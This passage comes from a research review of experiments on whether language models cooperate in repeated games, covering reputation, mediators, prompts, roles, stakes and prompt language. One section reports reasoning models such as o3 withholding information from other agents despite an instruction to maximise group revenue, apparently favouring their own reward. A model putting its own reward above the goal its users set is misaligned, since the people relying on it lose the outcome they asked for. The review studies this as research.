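- **Emotion:** after each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face. A cooperative partner showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the model, while a competitive partner did the reverse. Some partners always looked neutral.

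Three non-reasoning models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) played 702 games each. Three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) played 180 each.

Reasoning models did not cooperate less overall. Claude cooperated 56.8% of the time in the older version and 56.7% in the newer one, while OpenAI's cooperation rate rose from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 54.4% for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 52.3% of the time, within the range of the older models.

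The reasoning models were selective, cooperating in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. In the first experiment, the older models and people from an earlier study together averaged 74.4% with generous partners. The paper gives 33.4% for extortionate partners, but that is identical to its figure for partners with a bad reputation and doesn't fit its other averages, which imply a rate between 20% and 27%.

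The reasoning models still cooperated more with partners described as cooperative (61.9% of the time) than with those described as competitive (41.5%). Partners' facial expressions had no overall effect on the models' choices, but they changed the models' predictions of the partner's next move. The older models had cooperated more with partners who showed cooperative emotions.

With a generous partner, reasoning models therefore avoided the mistake of defecting early, which would have lost them points. Their response to extortion is harder to judge. In theory, the best reply to a fixed extortionate strategy in a long game is to keep cooperating, even though the extortioner scores more. Retaliating probably lost the models some points but denied their partner a larger gain. *SODE* (2026) describes the same pattern, with reasoning models ending near mutual defection against extortion and near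 mutual cooperation against generosity.

### The last round separates the models

De Melo and colleagues' models could identify the last round in advance, but the choices of reasoning and non-reasoning models in that round did not differ consistently. The table shows how often each player cooperated with a generous partner in round 20, with the counts for all three emotion conditions combined.

| Player | Cooperative reputation | Unknown reputation | Competitive reputation |
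|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57% | 53% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 98% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 71% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 67% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Extended reasoning doesn't lead every model to the most profitable move. GPT-5.2 played as a points maximiser should, cooperating with generous partners and then defecting in the last round, as GPT-5 had done in an earlier study. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning at high or maximum effort, always gave up the 2 extra points it could have earned by defecting in the last round.

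Models can also defect at the end of a game without extended reasoning. In Affonso's games of known length, GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, cooperated 90% of the time in round one, 47% in round nine and 1.5% in round ten.

### Was it the reasoning that changed?

De Melo and colleagues found that a newer generation of reasoning models cooperates well in repeated play, but their results can't show that reasoning caused it. They acknowledge that the newer models also differ from the older ones in training data, size and safety training. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but didn't ask the older models to do so in the main games.

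Affonso provides closer comparisons, using a mix of cooperation games that mostly lasted ten rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% to 31.0%), partly because it was quicker to cooperate again after a partner defected. The ordinary versions could also write out their thoughts before choosing, so these comparisons test only the effect of additional reasoning.

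*The Memory Curse* compares the same models with and without written reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, its more capable models often cooperated 100% of the time either way. In a trust game, where one player gives money to another and hopes to get some back, reasoning cut Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation by 93 percentage points. Reasoning can therefore sharply reduce cooperation, but this result comes from a comparison that selected the worst-affected game for each model, so it is weak evidence of the typical effect.

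In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected almost every time. This is still the strongest evidence of players lowering their own payoffs by defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it isn't clear how many of their partners would have reciprocated cooperation. Claude 3.7 mostly cooperated there with reasoning switched on.

### Self-interest or correct play?

These results could mean that reasoning training makes models narrowly self-interested. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to be generous, while reasoning methods carry over a competitive outlook from research on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The link to poker is speculative, and their experiments don't test it.

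Another reading is that reasoning training makes models better at working out the game as described. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) supports this. It trained a small reasoning model on economics problems, and the model then reached equilibrium more often in games it had not seen during training. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a model that learned to find equilibria would cooperate less there, even if training had not otherwise made it selfish.

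"Correct play" depends on a goal, though, and neither public goods study gave the models one. Li and Shirado explained how players earn points but didn't tell the models to maximise them, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal. Defection is the right answer only if a model assumes that only its own points matter. Reasoning models may make that assumption more readily because much of their training rewards finding the answer that scores best. That would be a kind of self-interest, but a single sentence in the prompt might remove it.

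De Melo and colleagues tested the models' understanding separately with a "harmony game", where cooperating always earns more than defecting. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were copying their partner or reacting to its reputation. The reasoning models cooperated every time, and they still cooperated in all but one case when the researchers set their thinking effort to the minimum. The improvement therefore seems to come largely from training rather than from long deliberation before each move. But a selfish player would also cooperate in this game, so the result doesn't rule out narrow self-interest.

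A better test needs to give the model a goal other than its own payoff. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model complete tasks using information the other copies held. The prompt told every player to maximise the group's total revenue, and sharing information carried no penalty, so the correct play was to share. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a program that played perfectly, o3-mini 50%, and o3 only 17%.

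To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 and o3-mini each completed over 90% as many tasks as the perfect program. When software made the requests and the models answered them, both fell below 20%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99%. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that were withholding information. This suggests those models gave more weight to their own reward than to the instruction, which fits the self-interest reading.

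But withholding earned the models nothing, so ordinary self-interest can't fully explain it. It's also unclear why o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in normal play, completed far fewer tasks once software made the requests. The software asked every holder for each missing piece of information, so o3-mini may have received more messages than it could handle. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect sharing shows that a reasoning model can follow a cooperative goal.

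None of the studies here switched reasoning on and off in one model while changing only δ and the stated goal, which would be the most direct test. If reasoning improves play, a model told to maximise its own points against a known grim-trigger partner should cooperate less at δ = 0.25 and more at δ = 0.9. If reasoning makes the model short-sighted, cooperation should fall at both values. *SODE* gives some reason to expect short-sightedness, because its reasoning models often calculated the expected payoff of a single turn and defected when cooperation would have earned more. Telling the model to maximise the pair's joint points would test for selfishness, since cooperating would be correct even in a single round.

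To separate the effect of training from that of reasoning, researchers need to compare versions of a model from different stages of its training. *Coopshift* (2026) does this using the same game rules for each version, and concludes that later training worsens the drop in cooperation that occurs when models remember more of the game.

### Human ability and repeated play

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 paper by David Rand and colleagues, which reported that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate. Researchers still dispute what that result means, but the pattern resembles the drop in cooperation when GPT-4o had to reason first.

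The human evidence on repeated play suggests the opposite. In Proto and colleagues' experiment, the higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate more when δ was high. Both findings can be true, because giving to strangers in a single round costs money, while cooperation in a long relationship can earn it.

Those groups diverged only after practice, whereas the studies comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models have mostly tested them without a record of earlier games. Researchers could match those conditions more closely by giving both versions of a model the results of many completed games and testing whether the reasoning version learns to cooperate faster.

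## Do models reciprocate and use reputation when partners change?

Most models take a stranger's past behaviour into account, but they cooperate much less with changing partners than with a fixed one. Hardly any of the studies had people play the same game, so it is hard to say how closely the models' behaviour resembles people's.

### Why a change of partner makes cooperation harder

With a fixed partner, the victim of a defection can retaliate in the next round. But if Ann defects against Ben and then moves on to play Carla, Ben can't retaliate. Carla has to do it for him, which she can do only if she knows what Ann did.

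*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* analyzes a donation game in which no two players meet twice. A donor can pay a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b, and players alternate between donor and recipient each round. If only the two players involved see the donor's choice, refusing has no later consequences, so every self-interested donor should refuse. If everyone sees it, a donor who refuses saves c now but can lose b in the next round, when the next donor may refuse to help them. Donating is then worthwhile if the discounted benefit δb is at least c.

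A list of a player's past moves doesn't show whether a defection was cheating or justified punishment. Suppose Ann cheats Ben, and Carla then punishes Ann by defecting against her. If Dan, who meets Carla next, has only a first-order record, which covers Carla's own past rounds, he may take her for a cheat and defect against her. Carla would then have done better not to punish Ann. A higher-order record also covers what Carla's past partners had done before they met her, so Dan can see that Ann had cheated Ben.

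The standing rule needs the longer record. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against someone else in good standing, so punishing a cheat doesn't hurt the punisher's standing. Players cooperate with those in good standing and defect against the rest. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this rule can sustain cooperation if players see complete higher-order records and δ is high enough. Each punishment is then in the punisher's own interest. For first-order records, they prove only that nobody gains by defecting first if the others are certain to punish it, but the others may have no reason to punish.

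### Six models and four games

The broadest test of changing partners is the benchmark that Tewolde and colleagues built. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played four games:

- A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2.
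- A public goods game in which three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share.
- The traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
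- A trust game in which one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The prompts told each model to maximise its own total points and gave the moves neutral names. In the repeated games, δ was 0.8, well above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5 for this prisoner's dilemma. Models saw the previous three rounds and played with either the same partners throughout or randomly chosen partners each round. In two further conditions, a mediator or a contract could change the incentives in a single round.

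The table shows the share of the possible gain that players achieved, where 0% is universal defection and 100% is universal cooperation. The figures for single games come from rescaling the paper's average payoffs.

| Game | Single round | Same partners | Changing partners, first-order records | Changing partners, higher-order records | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% | 83% | 84% |
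| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% | 47% | 88% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% | 67% | 71% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% | 81% | 78% |
| All four | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% | 70% | 80% |

In the first two games, every act of cooperation adds the same amount to the players' combined points, so these percentages are also cooperation rates.

The newer models nearly always defected in the single-round games. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point about 80% of the time. The same six models cooperated 77% of the time in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so most of their cooperation there depended on the game being repeated.

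Changing partners cut cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by about half. People also cooperate less when their partners change, but most of the small models Gao and Raffo tested showed no such drop.

Reputation didn't help in the traveler's dilemma, but misreading the records can't be the whole reason. In the first round, before any records existed, every model except the two Gemini models undercut in that game and free-rode in the public goods game 50% to 100% of the time.

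The Gemini models' better start seems to have lowered their earnings when partners changed. They earned the least in that setting, although they were the top scorers with a fixed partner or a mediator and did best of all with contracts. In the public goods game, the reasoning version averaged 1.01 points with first-order records and 0.95 with higher-order ones. If everyone had defected throughout, each player would have earned 1 point.

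### What the models did with the records

The first-order prompt listed what happened in a partner's last three rounds. The higher-order prompt added earlier rounds played by that partner's opponents, and by those opponents' own opponents, arranged as a branching tree. In the paper's sample prompt, the tree has 14 entries but describes only six matches, because most matches appear more than once. Tewolde and colleagues accept that higher-order records may have worked less well because of this format rather than the extra information.

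It isn't certain that higher-order records worked less well. Most of the gap between 32% and 23% comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, first-order records produced more cooperation in three of the five combinations of δ and history length tested, and higher-order records in the other two.

These trials also produced the odd result mentioned earlier, that models relying on reputation cooperated more when another round was less likely. With first-order records, the cooperation rate fell from 54% at δ = 0.7 to 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9. The pattern was much less clear with higher-order records, where the rate fell from 47% to 36% and then rose to 41%.

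When partners changed, models punished more readily than they rewarded. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Timing may explain part of this difference, since partners lacked a record only in the first round, and by later rounds the models had played against many defectors.

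### Mediators and contracts

In the last two conditions, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, and the players then voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most votes applied to the game.

A mediator makes the move for any player who delegates to it. A well-designed one cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating then earns 2 points instead of 1 if the partner also delegates. If the partner doesn't, delegating earns the same as defecting, so nobody can exploit a player who delegates.

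A contract sets payments for particular moves and takes effect only if everyone signs it. If a defector has to pay the partner 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better move whatever the partner does.

In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Mediators worked less well than contracts, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out the best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

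Contracts could divide the gains unevenly. In the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 it would have earned under full cooperation, because players could also collect payments from one another. Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs.

These are the best results in the benchmark, but they aren't evidence that models look ahead to later rounds, because there were none. A completely short-sighted player would also delegate to a good mediator. The models needed to be able to design suitable incentives, or at least recognise them.

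### Selection for higher payoffs

If cooperative models earn less than ruthless ones, users may switch to the ruthless ones and cooperation will disappear. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with a population that started with equal shares of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earned more against the current population gained a larger share of it.

In the single-round games, the selection process eliminated more cooperative models such as GPT-4o, and the players' share of the possible gain fell from 7% to 2%. With a fixed partner, the share rose from 59% to 99%, and with mediators or contracts it reached almost 100%. The increase was greatest in the repeated public goods game, from 33% to 99%.

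GPT-4o and Qwen sometimes defected when the others were cooperating, and they tended to do worse over time. The remaining models did well with each other. A model that scored well in a mixed population could also fail later. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff at the start but ranked second from last by the end.

The simulation reused the payoffs from the original games, which had three runs of each match-up, and changed only how common each model was, so the models themselves learned nothing. The result is good evidence that cooperating with a fixed partner was profitable among these six models, but it can't show whether cooperation would survive a new model trained to exploit them.

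The researchers couldn't run the simulation for games with changing partners, because those games don't give a separate payoff for each combination of models. This gap is important because the Gemini models' low scores in those games suggest that selection might have favoured the defectors.

### The reasons that models gave

The researchers used GPT-5.2 to check the models' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. They left out the version of Gemini that gave no reasoning. The most common reasons for cooperating under these mechanisms were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Beating the other player, reducing inequality and following a social norm almost never appeared in the reasoning.

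Models gave some reasons that were specific to repeated play. They often considered how their move would influence other players and whether they could trust those players. When partners changed, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations. Models, mostly Claude and Gemini, occasionally mentioned returning a kindness or an injury when partners were fixed, but not when partners changed.

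A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, and the prompt had already told the models to maximise their own points. But their behaviour fits their explanations, since they defected when the game had a single round and cooperated when it was repeated. Generosity alone would not explain this difference, so models can cooperate out of foresight. This foresight seems rough, because with fixed partners they cooperated about as much at δ = 0.7 as at 0.9.

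### Gossip, scores and groups

Models used reputation much better when other players told them how to judge someone. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, after each donor's choice, the recipient sent everyone a message in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. The table shows how often donors gave in games with no fixed end.

| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
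| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Without messages, giving can't earn anything back. Most of the models never gave, but GPT-4o mini gave 36% of the time. The paper concludes that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives, but DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved almost the same with its reasoning on or off.

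When the researchers replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, donations fell sharply unless players had been given a shared meaning for the two numbers. Even with a shared meaning, several models gave less than with full messages. Donors also became less willing to help a player who always refused, as word of the refusals spread.

Gossip may not be the only reason these results differ so much from the prisoner's dilemma results above. Later payoffs also counted for more in this game, with a discount factor of 0.99 instead of a δ of 0.8. Each population seems to have consisted of copies of a single model, so the agents didn't have to deal with the behavior of five other models.

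*SODE* tested a much simpler signal, a public score from −5 to 5 based on a player's past moves. Five small open models played single rounds with strangers who each had such a score. The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. The difference for the two ordinary models was 37 points.

The researchers also told the models either that future opponents would see their choice or that it would stay private. Making the choice public raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the others. This is the better test of foresight, because a player who cares only about its own payoff has no reason to cooperate in private, however good the stranger's score. The models therefore seem to have cooperated mainly because a stranger's score suggested the stranger deserved it, and only slightly to protect their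 own scores.

Group membership can also serve as a kind of reputation. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed models in small societies with two arbitrarily named groups. After ten rounds of sharing out points, each model divided points among itself and two candidates. Most of the 15 OpenAI models favoured their own group if its members had favoured each other, and they extended this to members they had never met.

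Chen then had the models choose between a stingy member of their own group and a generous outsider. Eleven models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group. The stronger models can evidently keep track of an individual's record when it conflicts with a group's. These were one-off decisions, though, so the models gained nothing by rewarding the generous candidate.

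### Repaying trust over six rounds

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people in a repeated trust game, but the partners stayed the same, so the game tests direct reciprocity. The sender starts with 12 points and can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 to a receiver, who gets three times that amount. The receiver, who also starts with 12 points, then returns as much as they like. Pairs played either one round or six.

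The researchers used the public chatbots ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini) between November 2023 and January 2024. They compared the chatbots with 82 women from an earlier experiment on the effects of testosterone.

In the single-round game, chatbots and people both offered about half of the sender's points. In the first round of the six-round game, people offered more, and Claude was the only chatbot to match them. Repayments differed in both games, as the first two columns of the table show. The last two columns show how much players adjusted to each other in the six-round game, in percentage points.

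| Player | Repaid in a single round | Repaid in the first of six rounds | Change in the next offer after a repayment 10 points higher | Change in repayment after an offer 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17% | 34% | +14.3 | +3.2 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 32% | 51% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Bard | about 27% | 17% | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Claude | 23% | 21% | −2.3 | +1.0 |

People doubled their repayments when the game had six rounds instead of one, and they then rewarded generous partners and punished stingy ones. ChatGPT-4 also repaid more in the six-round game, but its later offers hardly depended on how its partner had treated it. Bard and Claude repaid less in the first of the six rounds than in the single-round game, although they had more to gain from keeping the sender's trust. Over all six rounds, Claude repaid more than in the single-round game, but Bard did not.

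Ou and colleagues describe the chatbots' adjustments as random because several of them changed when a die roll could end the game early. Two of Claude's adjustments appeared in both versions of the game. Claude offered less after a generous repayment, whereas people offered more. It also repaid slightly more after a larger offer, a pattern that was stronger in people.

The method may have made the chatbots look less responsive than they were. Each query asked a chatbot to play five complete games against itself, so it may have written out plausible-looking sequences of moves rather than reacting to each one. All three chatbots are also long out of date.

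### How this compares with people's use of reputation

Wedekind and Milinski found that people give more to strangers who have been generous to others, and most of the models given a clear signal did the same. People may also share the models' trouble with higher-order records. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Manfred Milinski and others in which simple first-order rules explained people's choices better than higher-order rules did.

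They also cite an experiment from the same year, by Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues, as evidence that people and models differ. People tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity, the opposite of what the models did. But the experiment studied whether people who receive help go on to help someone else, which doesn't require knowing anything about that other person's record.

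These comparisons only concern the direction of the effects. The benchmark, the gossip experiment, *SODE* and Chen's study had no human participants, so they can't show whether models give reputation as much weight as people do. Gao and Raffo had human data for changing partners, but their players had no reputations. The closest comparison is the October 2026 experiment by de Melo and colleagues, in which players kept the same partner but first read a description of that partner's reputation. In the last round with a generous partner, a bad description reduced GPT-4o's cooperation far more than people's, and it didn't reduce Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at all.

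## Which prompts, settings and training change how models play?

Adding one sentence to the prompt can make a model always defect when it would otherwise cooperate with a cooperative partner. Assigned roles, the size of the payoffs, the language of the prompt and further training also change how models play. Most of these changes raise or lower a model's overall level of cooperation, and there is little evidence that they make it more sensitive to how long the game will last.

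### One sentence about the goal

Pal and colleagues repeated their five-question test nine times, each time adding a different sentence to the prompt and changing nothing else. Every version still told the model that its final reward was its total points over all rounds.

Four of the sentences encourage competition. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, when a short-sighted player would defect.

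| Model | No added sentence | "Maximize your own number of points." | "Think about winning." | "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | "Try to get more points than the other agent." |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

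Defection is a sensible response to the last two sentences, because a player who always defects will at least match its partner's score, and always cooperating rules out beating the partner. Models that defect here are following instructions, so we can't judge their foresight from these choices.

The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" adds almost nothing to the prompt's description of the reward, yet it made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect all 50 times in round one and after every outcome except mutual cooperation. When two copies of Claude play each other, it would lower their earnings from 3 points each per round to 1.

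GPT-5 hardly reacted. It still opened with cooperation every time, and it returned to cooperation after mutual defection in 38 of 50 cases.

A researcher might easily tell a model to maximise its own points just to make the task clear, and then report the resulting short-term play as the model's own tendency. Such instructions are common in this literature, but they don't always lead to short-term play. Tewolde and colleagues also used one, and their models cooperated 77% of the time in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner. Most of those models wrote out their reasoning first, whereas Pal and colleagues asked for a single character. That may explain the difference, although the models and the rest of the prompt also differed.

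Models already cooperated at or near 100% of the time in the first round and after mutual cooperation, so the four cooperative sentences could do little to raise cooperation there. They mainly changed what models did after a partner had exploited them (see the next table).

| Model | No added sentence | "Think about fair outcomes." | "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | "Be a saint." | "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." |
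|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 48 | 40 | 50 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 3 | 26 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The prompt "Be a saint" made every model except Llama cooperate in all five situations. Claude and GPT-4o also cooperated in all five when told to accumulate points without exploiting anyone, although that instruction doesn't require them to tolerate exploitation. A partner who always defected would earn 5 points a round against them, while they would earn none.

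Llama forgave an exploiter 13 times when nothing was added to the prompt, and at most four times when any one of nine sentences was added, including "Be a saint". It was also less forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the game could end. Llama may be reacting to any change in the prompt, regardless of what the new sentence means.

The ninth sentence, "Play like a pro", was meant to be neutral. It changed Llama's strategy to grim trigger and Claude's from Forgiver to win-stay, lose-shift. Claude had always returned to cooperating after exploiting its partner, but with this sentence it did so only five times in 50. The other three models changed little.

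### Roles and personalities

Researchers can also assign a model a role. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 altruistic, cooperative, competitive, selfish and control roles. One competitive role was a ruthless equities trader who enjoys outsmarting others. They wrote three descriptions for each type of role and combined each description with 30 variations in wording and layout, which made 450 simulated participants. The participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against four programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and two versions of tit-for-tat, one of which started by defecting. They also played a single-round dictator game.

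Cooperation was highest in the altruistic and cooperative roles, lower in the control role, and lowest in the selfish and competitive roles. Phelps and Russell had ten hypotheses and found convincing support for three:

- Altruistic and cooperative players cooperated more than selfish and competitive ones.
- Players were more cooperative in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than in the single-round dictator game.
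- Altruistic and cooperative players responded to how their opponent behaved.

The second result is not clear evidence of foresight, because the two games differ in more than their length. The other player in the dictator game has no decision to make. A single-round prisoner's dilemma would have been a much better comparison. The third result is more informative because it shows that a generous role need not produce unconditional cooperation.

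A prompt's description of the relationship between the players can affect play as much as its description of the player. Phelps and Russell discuss an experiment in which Lorè and Heydari presented games as a meeting between chief executives, a conference of industry leaders, a talk between rival colleagues or a chat between friends. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated as much as possible in the chat between friends and as little as possible in the other three settings.

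Telling a model to be cooperative may have little effect if it already cooperates by default. In a study reviewed by Pal and colleagues, Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies with an aggressive, neutral or cooperative attitude. The neutral and cooperative instructions led to similar play.

Giving models short biographies had mixed effects in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026). Split or Steal is a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, in which "split" means cooperate and "steal" means defect. The 20 biographies described characters such as a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit and a teacher who always keeps her word. Four small open models played as these characters against GPT-4.1 mini for 15 rounds at a time, exchanging a line of dialogue before each choice.

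Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 split in every round of most sessions, which suggests that many of the biographies made little difference to how they played. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 varied more. Across the models, trusting and dutiful personas cooperated most consistently, and the "analytical" group stole from a cooperating partner most often.

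The analytical result is weak because that group contained only two personas, an emotionally detached woman and a man who loves risk. The 160 sessions were spread over 20 personas, so these two account for about 16. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that they gave GPT-4.1 mini no policy for choosing its moves, so its behaviour may have contributed to the high cooperation rate. All the dialogue was in European Portuguese, and the results might differ in other languages.

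Leon and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Sakai and colleagues, which gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 different personality traits. Making the models more agreeable increased cooperation in all three, but raised concerns that others could exploit them.

A single word in the prompt can change how models play. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), groups of three models played a public goods game for ten rounds, with each player described as either cooperative or selfish. When described as selfish, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large contributed between 0% and 2% of the time. All players had instructions to maximise their personal payoff, which conflicted with the cooperative role.

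### Bigger payoffs in the same game

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which strategy is best. A larger study, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), tested whether this scaling changes how models play. The payoffs were penalties, and each player got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10.

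Three models played 1,800 ten-round games, and the prompt told them the length. The researchers trained a classifier to match each player's moves to one of four strategies. Permanent defection fell from about 39% of classified play at the lowest stakes to 18% at the highest. For GPT-4o it fell from 49% to 21%, while for Mistral Large it changed by a few percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku's cooperation rate increased by about 25 percentage points as the stakes rose.

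Huynh and colleagues contrast this with an evolutionary simulation, in which permanent defection reaches 97% at the highest stakes. But the simulated players copy whoever earns more, and do so more reliably when the payoff difference is larger. Larger payoffs therefore strengthen selection for defection. Stronger selection gives an individual player no reason to defect more, so the simulation isn't a good standard for judging the models.

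The stakes may not have caused the change either. Most of it happened between the multipliers 0.1 and 1, where the penalties also changed from decimals, such as 0.2 and 0.6, to whole numbers. Three small open models, tested with multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, showed a similar pattern. With English prompts, their permanent defection fell from 26–29% at 0.01 and 0.1 to less than 4% at 1 and 10. Cooperation then stopped rising, and sometimes fell, when the multiplier reached 100 or 1,000.

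In their 2025 study, Huynh and colleagues observed that Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese at the lowest stakes, seemed to misread the penalties and try to maximise them. This suggests that the decimals may have affected how models played.

Researchers can raise the stakes without changing the numbers in the payoff table. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, told GPT-4o that each point was worth $0.50, $50 or $5,000. Its choices in single-round games didn't change, but it already cooperated almost every time at $0.50, so higher stakes could hardly have made it more cooperative. Expressing the smallest penalties in whole units, for example as 20 cents instead of 0.2 dollars, would be a good way to separate the two explanations.

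The classifier's labels can also be ambiguous, because ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit several strategies equally well. About a quarter of the confidently classified players fitted more than one strategy, and the researchers counted them under each one. The fall in permanent defection is therefore more reliable than the estimated split between the cooperative strategies.

In their 2025 study, Huynh and colleagues warned that ten rounds may be too few to reveal reputation-building or forgiveness. They cited research on people suggesting that experiments with fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture learning rather than settled strategies. In their 2026 study, they extended the games to 30 rounds for the small open models. Stakes had much the same effect when they classified only the first ten of those rounds, so the effect probably isn't due to the shortness of the earlier games. They didn't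 run this check on the three larger models.

### The language of the prompt

The 2026 study also translated the game into five languages. The table shows the share of classified play that was permanent defection, averaged over all stakes.

| Language | Three larger models, ten rounds | Three small open models, 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 30% | 34% |
| Chinese | 28% | 18% |
| Vietnamese | 25% | 10% |
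| French | 24% | 14% |
| English | 22% | 15% |

Both the larger and the small models defected permanently most often in Arabic. The larger models did so least often in English, and the small ones in Vietnamese. Huynh and colleagues suggest that languages carry cultural associations from the training text. If so, those associations must differ considerably between models. Language could also affect play if models understand the rules less well in some languages.

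In their 2025 study, Huynh and colleagues give contradictory accounts of which language had the most permanent defection. They report in the main text that it was Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, but in the appendix that it was English, and that Vietnamese had the most unconditional cooperation.

In the public goods game, the same researchers found that models described as cooperative contributed more in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points. The difference was largest for GPT-4o, while Mistral Large contributed almost equally in both languages. Language can change a result, but a particular language doesn't necessarily make models more cooperative.

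The order in which a prompt lists the players may affect how models play. Huynh and colleagues found that the first-named player leaned towards permanent defection, while the second used a wider range of strategies.

### Preferences measured in people

Researchers can give models the preferences of real people instead of invented personas. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) used a standard measure of how much someone cares about another person's outcome relative to their own.

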